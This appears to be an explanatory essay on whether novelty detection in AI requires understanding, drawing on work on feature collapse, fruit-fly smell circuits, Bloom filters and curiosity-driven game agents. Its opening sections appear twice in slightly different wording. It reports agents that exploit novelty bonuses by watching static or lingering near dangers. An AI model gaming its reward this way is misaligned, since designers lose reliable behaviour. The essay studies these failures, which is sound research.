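# Does detecting novelty require understanding?

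## The argument, and what counts as understanding

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the ones a system learned from. Its everyday uses are mostly industrial, such as catching intruders on a computer network, defects on a production line, and machines that are about to fail. Nobody can train a system on every situation it will meet, so a common proposal in AI safety is to build systems that recognise an unfamiliar situation and then stop, or ask a person what to do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets two goals for a system working under conditions unlike its training. It should often perform well, and it should be able to tell when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for human input. One of the paper's examples is an office-cleaning robot that has never come across a pet and tries to wash one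 with soap. With a working novelty detector, the robot would only have to register that the pet is not one of the things it learned to clean, and leave it alone, without knowing what a pet is or what soap does to it.

Amodei and colleagues point out that a system in a completely strange environment may have no hope of giving right answers and can still estimate its own risk of error correctly, since it only has to output a large number. There is an argument, however, that detecting novelty requires much more understanding than this suggests. A detector can only pick up what its internal representation encodes, and a new, dangerous situation may be indistinguishable in that representation from an old, harmless one.

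### How a detector works

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, came to the problem through stream insects. His team built a classifier that sorted photographs of them into 54 classes with about 90 per cent accuracy. The difficulty, Dietterich (2021) explained in *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, was that nets also collect things outside those classes. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects and the world about 76,000, and field samples also contain small rocks, leaves and trash. The classifier can only output one of its 54 classes, so it assigns one even to a leaf.

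A novelty detector assesses the leaf before the classifier does. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) splits the process into parts. An encoder turns the photograph into a representation (also called an embedding), which is a list of numbers, often the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. A scoring function reduces that list to a single number measuring how unfamiliar the input is. If the number reaches a threshold, the detector flags the input; otherwise, the classifier labels it as usual. In this design, the classifier and the detector share one encoder.

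One common scoring function is the max logit, the classifier's highest raw class score, where a low value is a sign of novelty. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the representation lies from the training data, scaled by how much those data vary in each direction. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, in which the detector computes a novelty score against each known class and compares the smallest with the threshold.

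A detector can miss novel inputs or wrongly flag familiar ones, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other. For the insects, a rough estimate from 2011 put the equal error rate at 20 per cent, meaning that at the threshold where the two rates match, the detector misses one unfamiliar specimen in five and wrongly flags one familiar specimen in five. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random novel input above a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

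An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and near-OOD if it also closely resembles the training data. An unknown unknown is a kind of situation that neither the designers nor the system accounted for. The extra insect species don't really qualify, since everyone on the project knew they existed. The safety proposal matters most for unknown unknowns, because nobody can write rules for them or collect examples in advance.

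### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A detector's score depends on an input only through the input's representation.
2. Two inputs with the same representation therefore get the same score.
3. To guarantee a flag for every dangerous novelty without flagging everything, the representation must separate the new from the known wherever the difference matters.
4. Knowing which differences matter is a large part of understanding a situation.

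So a detector that comes with a guarantee already contains a large part of the understanding it was supposed to make unnecessary.

A toy example illustrates the first two premises. Suppose that each object has two coordinates and the encoder keeps only the first. A known object sits at (1, 0) and a new one at (1, 50). They are 50 apart in the input, but the encoder maps both to 1, so the distance between their representations is 0. Any scoring function, however much computation it uses, gives both objects the same score, so any threshold that flags the new object also flags the known one. If every new object differs from the known ones only in the second coordinate, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

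An encoder throws away a coordinate when its training gives it no reason to keep it. Garrepalli notes that telling *k* classes apart takes only log₂ *k* bits of information, rounded up. For the 54 insect classes that is six bits, and the task requires nothing else from the photograph. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) counts this ability to ignore irrelevant features among the strengths of classifier networks, but also describes the drawback, usually called feature collapse, in which the activations for new inputs can become indistinguishable from those for the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse geometrically. The encoder maps some new inputs to the same points as familiar ones, at the same distance from the centre of every class, so any density estimate treats them as equally ordinary.

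*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a proof for one important case, a network that learns from labelled data of a single domain, such as one type of medical image. The proof concludes that the mutual information between the domain and the representation is zero, so the representation contains no information about what kind of image it came from. The paper's remedy is to keep the existing scoring methods but apply them to a representation that preserves information about the domain. If the first two premises hold, the representation is the right thing to change.

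In the 2021 slides, Dietterich wrote that scoring novelty with a classifier "should not work", for the reason just given, but that it "works fairly well". He had no theory of why the representations become less specialised than expected. Premise 2 is a matter of logic, but only experiments can show how often it causes trouble in real networks.

Premise 3 needs its qualification about not flagging everything. A system that flags every input will catch every novel one without any understanding, but it is useless.

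The argument depends most on premise 4. An obvious objection to this premise is that nobody has to know which differences matter if the encoder keeps them all. In the toy example, the distance is 50 again if the encoder keeps both coordinates.

In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) worked out what goes wrong with that. In their model, a familiar input is *d* numbers, each varying independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new input is the same except that one number is shifted by Δ. The detector scores an input by its squared distance from the centre. This score averages *d* for familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of √(2*d*), and *d* + Δ² for new ones. Each extra number the encoder keeps adds random variation to the score but leaves the Δ² difference unchanged, so at a fixed rate of false alarms, the detector's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion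 to 1/√*d*.

A shift of 3 adds 9 to the score, and the noise reaches 9 when the encoder keeps about 40 numbers. A shift of 50, as in the toy example, adds 2,500, and it takes about three million numbers to produce that much noise. So a detector can still find an enormous difference when the encoder keeps many irrelevant numbers, but a moderate one is soon lost in the noise. The effect also appears in a small medical dataset, where Reiss and colleagues trained a detector only on healthy patients and tried to pick out patients with diabetes. As they added patient attributes in order of relevance, detection improved up to the fourth attribute and got worse with each of the remaining four.

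The theorem covers only detectors that add everything up. A detector could instead check each number separately and report the most extreme one. The largest of a million such random values is typically only about 5, so a shift of 50 would stand out however many irrelevant numbers the encoder kept. But this works only if the novelty falls along one of the numbers being checked, rather than being spread thinly over thousands. Choosing numbers that meet this condition again requires judging which differences matter.

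*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) gives the example of a detector trained only on ordinary birds, which should flag a bird with a very long beak. The photographs also vary in species, pose and background, and an odd background can make a picture rare without making it interesting. Unlike interest, rarity has a mathematical definition, but how rare an input is depends on the representation used to measure it. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) stresses that this choice of representation is arbitrary.

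I think premise 4 survives all this in a slightly weaker form: somebody has to decide which differences matter.

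## The argument, and what counts as understanding

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the ones a system learned from. Its everyday uses are mostly industrial, such as detecting intruders on a computer network, defects on a production line, or machines that are about to fail. Nobody can train a system on every situation it will meet, so a common proposal in AI safety is to build systems that recognise an unfamiliar situation and then stop or ask a person what to do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets two goals for a system in conditions unlike its training. It should often perform well, and it should be able to tell when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for human input. One of the paper's examples is an office-cleaning robot that has never come across a pet and tries to wash one with soap. With a working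 novelty detector, the robot would only have to register that the pet is not one of the things it learned to clean, and leave it alone. It could do this without any idea of what a pet is or what soap does to it.

Detecting novelty seems easier than responding to it correctly. Amodei and colleagues point out that a system in a completely strange environment may have no hope of giving right answers but can still estimate its own risk of error, since it only has to output a large number. Arguably, though, the difference in difficulty is much smaller than it looks, because a detector can only pick up what its internal representation of a situation encodes, and that representation may not distinguish a new and dangerous situation from an old and harmless one.

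### How a detector works

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, worked on a project that ran into the problem when classifying stream insects. The project's classifier sorted photographs of them into 54 classes with about 90 per cent accuracy. But as Dietterich explained in *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (2021), the nets also collected things outside those classes. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects and the world about 76,000, and field samples also contain small rocks, leaves and trash. The classifier could only choose among its 54 classes, so it would assign even a leaf to one of them.

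A novelty detector checks the leaf before the classifier labels it. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) splits this process into parts. An encoder turns the photograph into a representation (or embedding), a list of numbers that are often the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. A scoring function turns that list into a single number for how unfamiliar the input is. If the number reaches a threshold, the detector flags the input; otherwise, the classifier answers as usual. In this design, the classifier and the detector share one encoder.

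One of the many scoring functions in common use is the max logit, the classifier's highest raw class score. A low max logit is a sign of novelty. Another common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the representation lies from the training data, scaled by how much those data vary in each direction. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) describe a general form that computes a novelty score against each known class and compares the smallest score with the threshold.

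Setting the threshold means trading missed novel inputs against false alarms. For the insects, a rough estimate from 2011 put the equal error rate at 20 per cent. This means that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector misses one unfamiliar specimen in five and wrongly flags one familiar specimen in five. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random novel input above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

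An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and near-OOD if it also closely resembles that data. An unknown unknown is a kind of situation that neither the designers nor the system anticipated. The extra insect species don't really qualify, since biologists knew they existed. The safety proposal matters most for unknown unknowns, because nobody can write rules for them or collect examples in advance.

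### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A detector's score depends on an input only through the input's representation.
2. Two inputs with the same representation therefore get the same score.
3. To guarantee a flag for every dangerous novelty without flagging everything, the representation must separate the new from the known wherever the difference matters.
4. Knowing which differences matter is a large part of understanding a situation.

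So a detector that comes with a guarantee already contains a large part of the understanding it was supposed to make unnecessary.

A toy example illustrates the first two premises. Suppose each object has two coordinates and the encoder keeps only the first. A known object at (1, 0) and a new one at (1, 50) are 50 apart in the input, but the encoder represents both as the number 1. Any scoring function applied to this representation gives both objects the same score, however much computation it uses, so a threshold that flags the new object also flags the known one. If new objects differ from known ones only in the second coordinate, the AUROC is 0.5.

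An encoder may discard a coordinate because its training didn't reward keeping it. Telling *k* classes apart takes only log₂ *k* bits, rounded up, as Garrepalli notes. That is six bits for the 54 insect classes, and the task requires nothing else from the photograph. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) counts this ability to ignore irrelevant features among the strengths of classifier networks. But it also leads to feature collapse, in which the activations for new inputs can become indistinguishable from those for the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this geometrically, with some new inputs mapped onto familiar ones, at the same distance from the centre of every class, and so given the same density.

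*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves one important case. When a network learns from labelled data of a single domain, such as one type of medical image, the mutual information between the domain features and its representation is zero, meaning the representation contains no information about them. The paper keeps the existing detection methods but gives them a representation that preserves the domain features. Changing the representation is the right remedy if the first two premises hold.

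In the 2021 slides, Dietterich wrote that scoring novelty with a classifier "should not work", for the reason just given, but that it "works fairly well". He had no theory of why the representations don't become as specialised as expected. Premise 2 is a matter of logic, but how often it causes trouble in practice has to be measured.

Premise 3 needs its qualification about not flagging everything because a system that flags every input would miss nothing novel and require no understanding. Such a system would be useless, since it would stop at every input.

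The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which faces an obvious objection. If the encoder keeps every difference, nobody has to know which ones matter. In the toy example, keeping both coordinates makes the distance 50 again.

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) explain what goes wrong with that in *No Free Lunch*. In their model, a familiar input consists of *d* numbers that vary independently around zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new input is the same except for a shift of size Δ in one of the numbers. The detector in effect scores an input by its squared distance from the centre. For familiar inputs, this score averages *d* and has a standard deviation of √(2*d*). New inputs score Δ² higher on average, but the score's random variation grows with every number the encoder keeps, so at a fixed rate of false alarms the detector's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*.

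A shift of 3 adds 9 to the score, and the noise reaches 9 when the encoder keeps about 40 numbers. A shift of 50, as in the toy example, adds 2,500, and the noise reaches that level only when the encoder keeps about three million numbers. An enormous difference can therefore be detected among far more irrelevant numbers than a moderate one. The effect also appears in a small medical dataset, on which Reiss and colleagues tried to identify patients with diabetes using a detector trained only on healthy patients. They added patient attributes in order of relevance. Detection improved up to the fourth attribute and got worse with the remaining four.

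The theorem covers only detectors that add everything up. A detector could instead check each number separately and report the most extreme one. The largest of a million such random values is typically only about 5, so a shift of 50 would stand out however many irrelevant numbers the encoder kept. But this works only if the novelty is concentrated in one of the numbers the detector checks, and choosing numbers that concentrate it is again a judgement about which differences matter.

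Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, uses bird photographs to distinguish rarity from interest. A detector trained only on ordinary birds should flag one with a very long beak. But the photographs also vary in species, pose and background, and an odd background can make a picture rare without making it interesting to anyone. Unlike rarity, interest has no mathematical definition. Even an input's rarity depends on the representation in which it is measured, and the choice of representation is arbitrary, as *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) stresses.

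Premise 4 still holds in a slightly weaker form, which is that somebody has to decide which differences matter, though it need not be the system. Designers can decide, and they routinely do for hazards they know about. They can't do this for unknown unknowns because, as Reiss and colleagues concede, anomalies are by nature likely to defy one's prior expectations.

### Three degrees of understanding

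How much the argument proves depends heavily on what "understanding" means, and the word covers at least three different things here.

The least demanding sense of understanding is encoding, which requires only that the system represent the feature. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, recall a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among stripes of a single orientation. When the experimenters later shook a rod in front of two of these kittens, the one raised among stripes parallel to the rod ran to play with it and the other ignored it. Dietterich and Guyer wonder whether deep networks can also detect only the kinds of variation that were present in training.

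Relevance is a stronger requirement because the system must treat the feature as mattering. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, measure this by regret, the extra loss an agent suffers compared with the best available action. They tried it on CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length did not affect the performance of a near-optimal agent that still assumed the old values, but a sideways force on the cart hurt it. All of these changes are novel, but only the force was worth an alarm. However, regret is available only after the fact, and they warn against deciding too firmly in advance what matters to a task.

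Boult and colleagues also make a distinction close to the one between encoding and relevance. They call a novelty "imperceptible" if it never reaches the agent's observations, and "ignored" if the agent does not flag it. However, a novelty that the sensors pick up and the encoder then drops counts as ignored in their terms, but as a failure of encoding in this argument.

The most demanding degree of understanding is prediction, where the system can work out what follows from the feature. Detection sometimes requires this. When dust or debris blocks a rain gauge, it reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading in most places. The reading is encoded perfectly and clearly matters, but inspecting it alone can't reveal the fault. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, compared methods that predict what a gauge should read from its neighbours' readings. This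 is simple statistical prediction that uses no meteorology, and it works well when gauges fail one at a time. It struggles when a dust storm blocks a whole cluster, because the neighbours read zero too. Methods that reason about all the stations jointly do better.

Prediction also matters after a system flags something as novel. Liu and colleagues imagine a hotel robot that greets guests. To respond properly to an unfamiliar figure in the lobby, the robot must work out whether the figure is a guest, a delivery worker or a dog, which takes "rich world knowledge". Stopping and calling a member of staff takes much less, so the safety proposal usually requires only that.

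Philosophers of AI have proposed similar hierarchies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model that has formed features for concepts, one that has learned factual connections between them and tracks changes in the world, and one that has found a compact principle behind the facts. The first is close to encoding, and the other two are closer to prediction. None of the three corresponds to relevance, the degree of understanding that premise 4 is about.

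If understanding means encoding, the argument is almost undeniable but not very threatening. Many systems encode a feature without understanding it in the ordinary sense, so detection could still be much easier than understanding. If understanding means relevance, the conclusion is substantial and the drowning effect gives it real support, though designers may be able to supply the relevance from outside. If understanding means prediction, the conclusion would badly weaken the case for detection, which would then save almost no work, but the premises don't establish that. The rain gauge example shows that some detection requires prediction, and the example of a leaf among insects suggests that plenty of it doesn't.

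### No guarantee is not the same as no use

The premises imply that a detector with an incomplete representation cannot be guaranteed to catch every dangerous input, but they don't imply anything about how many it will miss. A detector that catches most foreign specimens can still be useful in a stream survey, where a miss means one miscounted insect. The same miss rate may be unacceptable where a single miss can kill someone. A detector can also add risk if people become less careful because it is running. Amodei and colleagues warn that safety checks built on trained models "may fail silently and unpredictably" when the data shift, and people relying on the detector could mistake a silent failure for a safe situation.

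Dietterich kept these two questions apart when he made the argument in a discussion of self-driving cars on the forum LessWrong. The post being discussed, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, defends the idea of AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. In one version of its design, a neural network drives the car and a small, formally verified program blocks any action that breaks a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A car that follows those rules should not cause accidents, provided its sensors are correct and other road users obey the law.

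Dietterich objected that this is the standard method of safety engineering, which works well for known hazards and component failure rates but is hard to extend to perception. Novelty detection relies on a representation that separates the unknowns from the knowns. He wrote that existing density estimators can detect novelty given such a representation, but he believed it impossible to guarantee one. The best anyone can do is ensure that representations capture all the variability already known, and he considered vision foundation models, large networks trained on very broad collections of images, "a practical way forward" for doing so. He thought prediction was difficult too, since new kinds of personal vehicle keep coming onto the market and their riders move in highly variable ways, and he concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

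The post's author accepted that as a general claim but denied that it applied to the narrower claim about cars that do not *cause* accidents. The author compared this to proving a program free of known technical exploits, which is worth doing even though it will not stop a con artist from talking an employee out of a password. Dietterich then suggested the label "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far the assumptions shrink. The author renamed the post accordingly.

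The author's reply is fair, but it only moves the problem to the assumption that "the sensors are correct." That assumption now has to cover the case the argument is about, in which the car's encoder maps a vehicle unlike any in the training data onto something harmless. Dietterich offered the impossibility as a belief and gave no proof. Formal results on when an agent can safely rely on asking for help are a separate matter.

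### Five replies

Everyone in this debate can accept premise 2. Critics of the argument reply that the required representation is easier to get than premises 3 and 4 suggest, or that safety is possible without the guarantee.

- Missing familiar features are signal enough: a new object activates fewer of the features a network has learned, as Dietterich and Guyer propose, so the network need not represent what is new about it.
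- A separate detector can have its own representation, so that whatever the main system discards in learning its task is still available to the alarm.
- Large pretrained models already supply the features, because their training data are so broad that most differences which matter have left some trace.
- Measuring similarity is easier than understanding, since a system can compare the present situation with stored ones without any account of what either of them is.
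- False alarms are tolerable, so a crude detector will do, provided that stopping is cheap and someone is there to answer the call.

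## How a fruit fly recognises a new smell

Fruit flies recognise new smells with a very simple neural circuit, which makes them a good example for the view that measuring similarity is easier than understanding. *A neural data structure for novelty detection* (Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues, 2018) describes how the circuit works.

The fly has 50 types of smell receptor, so a smell enters the brain as 50 firing rates. A second layer of neurons adjusts these rates so that their average is nearly the same for every smell at every concentration. About 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells then each add up about six of the 50 rates, chosen at random. Finally, an inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5 per cent of Kenyon cells. The 100 or so cells that still fire are the smell's tag, and two very different smells have tags that share few or no cells.

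An output neuron called MBON-α′3 receives input from 350 of the Kenyon cells, about 20 of which fire for any given smell. Its response is the sum of their activity, weighted by the strength of each connection (synapse). Hattori and colleagues recorded from this neuron in 2017 and found that it responds strongly to a new smell but much less after a few repetitions. In the model they proposed, dopamine weakens the synapses of the active cells at each exposure and strengthens those of the others. A new smell therefore activates the neuron through stronger synapses than a familiar one does. A strong response also makes the fly alert, an effect that disappears when experimenters silence the neuron. None of this requires the fly to know what the smell comes from or whether it is dangerous.

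If the model is right, a second smell should get a weaker response the more cells it shares with the first. Dasgupta and colleagues checked this against the recordings by simulating the Kenyon cells for pairs of smells. The overlap between tags correlated at −0.94 with the recorded response. There were only a few pairs, and the overlaps came from a simulation, but the result held when they left out any one pair. *A neural theory for counting memories* later reanalysed the same data and interpreted the circuit as a counter. In its "1-2-3-many" model, the response after *r* exposures is roughly e^(−*r*) of the original, which is 37 per cent after one, 14 per cent after two and 5 per cent after three.

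### The same method in a computer

Computer scientists already had a similar method, the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom proposed in 1970. It checks whether an item belongs to a collection without storing the whole collection. A search engine's crawler, for instance, can use one to check whether it has visited a page before.

Dasgupta and colleagues describe a version with a row of slots that all start at 1. To store an item, the computer applies several hash functions, each of which turns the item into an arbitrary but repeatable slot number, and sets those slots to 0. In their example, which uses three hash functions, "zinfandel" clears slots 1, 8 and 12, and "pinot noir" clears slots 3, 6 and 14. To check a wine, the computer looks up its three slots. If any still holds a 1, the wine is certainly new, because storing it would have cleared all three. But "chardonnay", which nobody has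 stored, hashes to slots 1, 3 and 6. Zinfandel and pinot noir have already cleared those slots, so the filter reports chardonnay as familiar.

The fuller the filter is, the more often it wrongly classifies new items as familiar. A typical filter has ten slots per item. With 1,000 items, 10,000 slots and three hash functions, about 26 per cent of the slots hold a 0, so all three of a new item's slots hold a 0 about 0.26³ of the time, or 1.7 per cent. If the same filter has to hold 10,000 items, 95 per cent of its slots hold a 0 and it classifies about 86 per cent of new items as familiar.

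The fly's circuit improves on a Bloom filter by measuring how new a smell is. A Bloom filter can't distinguish a slight variation from something completely different, because ordinary hash functions send similar items to unrelated slots. In the fly, similar smells share Kenyon cells. If five of a smell's 20 synapses are already weak, its novelty is about 15/20, or 0.75. Dasgupta and colleagues built a filter on this principle and tested it on numerical descriptions of images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.535 with each item's true distance from the nearest stored one, compared with 0.345 for an earlier similarity-sensitive filter and 0.002 for an ordinary Bloom filter.

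The fly's filter would fill up too if weakened synapses never recovered. If each smell activated a random set of 20 cells, a dozen smells would weaken half of the 350 synapses, and a completely new smell would produce only half the full response. Idle synapses strengthen again, which prevents this but also makes a smell novel again if the fly hasn't met it for a long time.

### What the fly cannot register

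The first two premises of the argument apply to the fly as to any other detector. A gas that excites none of the 50 receptor types doesn't change the tag, even if it is poisonous, and two substances get the same tag if each receptor type responds equally to both. The step that evens out the firing rates also discards information by making activity nearly the same at every concentration, so a familiar smell should still seem familiar at a strength the fly has never encountered.

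Within the range of its receptors, though, the fly has an advantage over an image classifier. A network trained to sort insects into 54 classes isn't trained to keep information that doesn't help with the sorting. The fly's Kenyon cells are wired at random, so their wiring isn't biased towards any task. An encoder shaped by experience can lose more information, as the experiment with kittens raised among stripes suggests.

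In a normal cat, the visual cortex contains cells tuned to lines of every orientation. Blakemore and Cooper (1970), in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*, kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when each saw stripes of a single orientation. After almost 300 hours among the stripes, neither kitten had any cells that responded to lines perpendicular to the ones it had seen, as far as the researchers could find. This fits the kittens' behaviour when shown a rod, since only the kitten raised among stripes parallel to the rod played with it. Pettigrew, in *Line Detectors, Lion Detectors, and the Critical period*, adds that when someone turned the rod the other way, the other kitten played with it instead, so the difference can't have been that one kitten was less playful.

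The rod presumably formed an image on both kittens' retinas, so the loss was beyond the retina. Pettigrew reports a similar loss in people who grew up with uncorrected astigmatism, which blurs lines of one orientation. Even with glasses that make the image on the retina perfectly sharp, they remain worse at seeing fine lines of that orientation.

Later researchers disputed how complete the kittens' loss was. *Modification of cortical orientation selectivity in the cat by restricted visual experience* (Stryker and Sherk, 1975) re-examined the effect. *Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex* then reported a larger experiment, in which nine cats wore goggles with lines inside and the experimenters didn't know during the recordings which orientation each cat had seen. Blakemore and Cooper thought cells had switched to the orientation the kittens saw, but the goggle experiment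 found many cells that had lost their selectivity or stopped responding, according to *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*.

The early studies also disagreed about the size of the effect. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* lists some that found no cells for the missing orientation, some that found no change and some that found a partial bias. Later imaging of large areas of cortex also suggested a bias, with roughly 60 per cent more area devoted to the orientation the animals had seen. The behavioural evidence is also limited. *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods* reports that careful vision tests took so long that the cats were adults by the end and might have partly recovered. The experiments are therefore good evidence that experience can weaken the encoding of a feature, but much weaker evidence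 that experience can remove that encoding entirely.

### The noisy television

Encoding everything would avoid these losses, but then almost every input would be new in some respect. Researchers who build game-playing agents have repeatedly run into this problem because they often use novelty as a reward.

An agent that learns only from its score makes little progress when points are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to collect keys and avoid deadly obstacles across the 24 rooms of the first level, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Their method uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*). The second is trained to predict that list, using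 the screens the agent has already seen. The bonus is the squared prediction error, which is small for screens similar to those the second network was trained on and large for new kinds of screen.

This closely resembles the fly's circuit, with a random encoder and a response that weakens with exposure. The agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Even an agent that received only the bonus, and never the score, consistently found more than half of the rooms. However, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that the bonus eventually disappears as the second network learns to generalise. The effect is much like a Bloom filter filling up.

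The opposite problem is that the novelty may never wear off. This is easiest to see with an older kind of bonus, which rewards the agent for failing to predict what it will see next. Static on a television screen is never predictable, so an agent can collect this bonus forever by watching it. Burda and colleagues saw a form of this "noisy TV" problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. An agent with the older bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms, and averaged 400 points.

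A couple of months earlier, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had put a television in a virtual maze with nine rooms and let the agent change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. Burda and colleagues also compared several representations, and argued that a good one should be "sufficient", containing everything important, and "compact", leaving out what is irrelevant. Raw pixels leave out nothing, and agents that used them did badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors.

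Static can still distract an agent that uses random network distillation, because each frame is a screen the agent hasn't seen before. The method was meant to solve the television problem by having a second network predict the output of the random network, which is always the same for the same screen. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2023) tested random network distillation in a maze where the agent could watch white noise at any time, and it did poorly. They then added a memory of past prediction errors, so that a familiar kind of surprise no longer earned a bonus. With the memory, the agent scored 0.9 out of 1, slightly ahead of the 0.85 for an agent with no novelty bonus. No other novelty-seeking agent in the test beat the agent without a bonus.

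Another remedy is to represent only what the agent can affect. This excludes a television that changes by itself, but it fails once the agent has the remote control, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains. The paper proposes having the agent also predict how noisy each outcome will be, and subtracting the predicted noise from the bonus.

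More recent methods reward the agent for learning. The method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards it for how much its predictions have improved since the last update. Static stays just as unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent soon gets no reward for watching it. In a simple simulation of a car on a hill, adding a source of noise made the agent visit 12 per cent fewer states with this method and 38 per cent fewer with random network distillation. Without the noise, however, the agent visited only 76 per cent of the states with this method, compared with about 90 per cent with several older ones.

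The problem is still a standard test for new methods. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world in which half the cells show something learnable and half show noise, and *CIG* (2026) lets the agent scramble the floor's colours at any time. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the trend as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

That trend supports premise 4, since researchers could make novelty useful only by adding a judgement about which novelty counts. But whether something can be learned is a poor guide to whether it matters. A safety alarm based on learning progress would soon stop reacting to brakes that fail at random, because no amount of data would let it predict the next failure.

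Even a good novelty score doesn't determine how a system should respond to novelty. Once the agent trained with random network distillation had collected the points it had learned to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or moving in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, the score was high where a safety system should stop, but the agent went towards the danger because its designers had rewarded novelty.

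The fly's signal is just as indiscriminate. *Novelty detection in early olfactory processing of the honey bee, Apis mellifera* notes that any new smell can trigger it. Of the three degrees of understanding, the circuit needs only encoding. It lacks relevance, since it responds the same way to an unfamiliar fruit and an unfamiliar poison, and it makes no predictions about either. This probably does the fly little harm, because a false alarm takes only a moment of attention and evolution has presumably given the fly receptors for many of the chemicals that matter to it.

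## Image classifiers that notice what is missing

Image classifiers have no counterpart to the fly's novelty neuron, but their class scores still indicate fairly well whether an object belongs to any known class. In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which says that a new object gets low scores mainly because it lacks features the network has learned, not because the network detects anything new in it. If so, a detector can flag an object without encoding what is new about it, which directly challenges premise 3.

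### Two ways to score an image

Each activation in a classifier's second-to-last layer measures how strongly some learned pattern appears in the image. The last layer has a separate list of weights for each class, with one weight per pattern. To get a class's logit, the network multiplies each activation by the class's weight for that pattern and adds up the products. The max logit is the largest of these sums.

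Suppose a classifier is trained only on dogs and trains and has three features, for fur, snouts and wheels. Their weights are 3, 2 and 0 for the dog class, and 0, 0 and 5 for the train class. A dog with activations of 1, 1 and 0 gets a dog logit of 5 and a train logit of 0, so its max logit is 5. A cat might have activations of 1, 0.2 and 0, for a max logit of 3.4. A threshold of 4 would flag the cat as novel because it hardly has a snout. Its whiskers make no difference because no feature responds to them.

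The Mahalanobis distance uses the same activations differently. The detector first averages the activations of each class's training images, which gives every class *k* a centre *μ*ₖ. It then pools the deviations from these centres across all classes to compute a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. For a new image with activations *z*, the squared distance from class *k* is (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ), and the smallest of these squared distances is the novelty score. If the activations vary independently, the formula divides each squared deviation by that activation's variance and adds up the results. A deviation of 2 then adds 1 to the score if the variance is 4, but 16 if the variance is 0.25.

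The max logit depends mostly on features that have large weights for the winning class, while the Mahalanobis distance uses every feature and scales it the same way for every class.

### What lowers the score

Dietterich and Guyer first counted the features that images activated in a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Images from those six classes activated about 10 features above a level of 1, while images from the four new classes activated only about 6.

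The missing features could belong to the background rather than the object. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL, a collection of photographs with a precise outline for every object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, trains and potted plants, and kept seven others, including cats, cars and bottles, as novel. They then heavily blurred the object in each picture and left the background sharp. If a feature's activation changed, the feature depended at least partly on the object. "Presence" features became less active after the blurring, and "absence" features became more active. Either type can count for or against a class, depending on the sign of its weight.

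Image 838 had the lowest max logit of the 857 novel images. The table shows how much each type of feature lowered its logit, compared with an average image of the class the network assigned it to.

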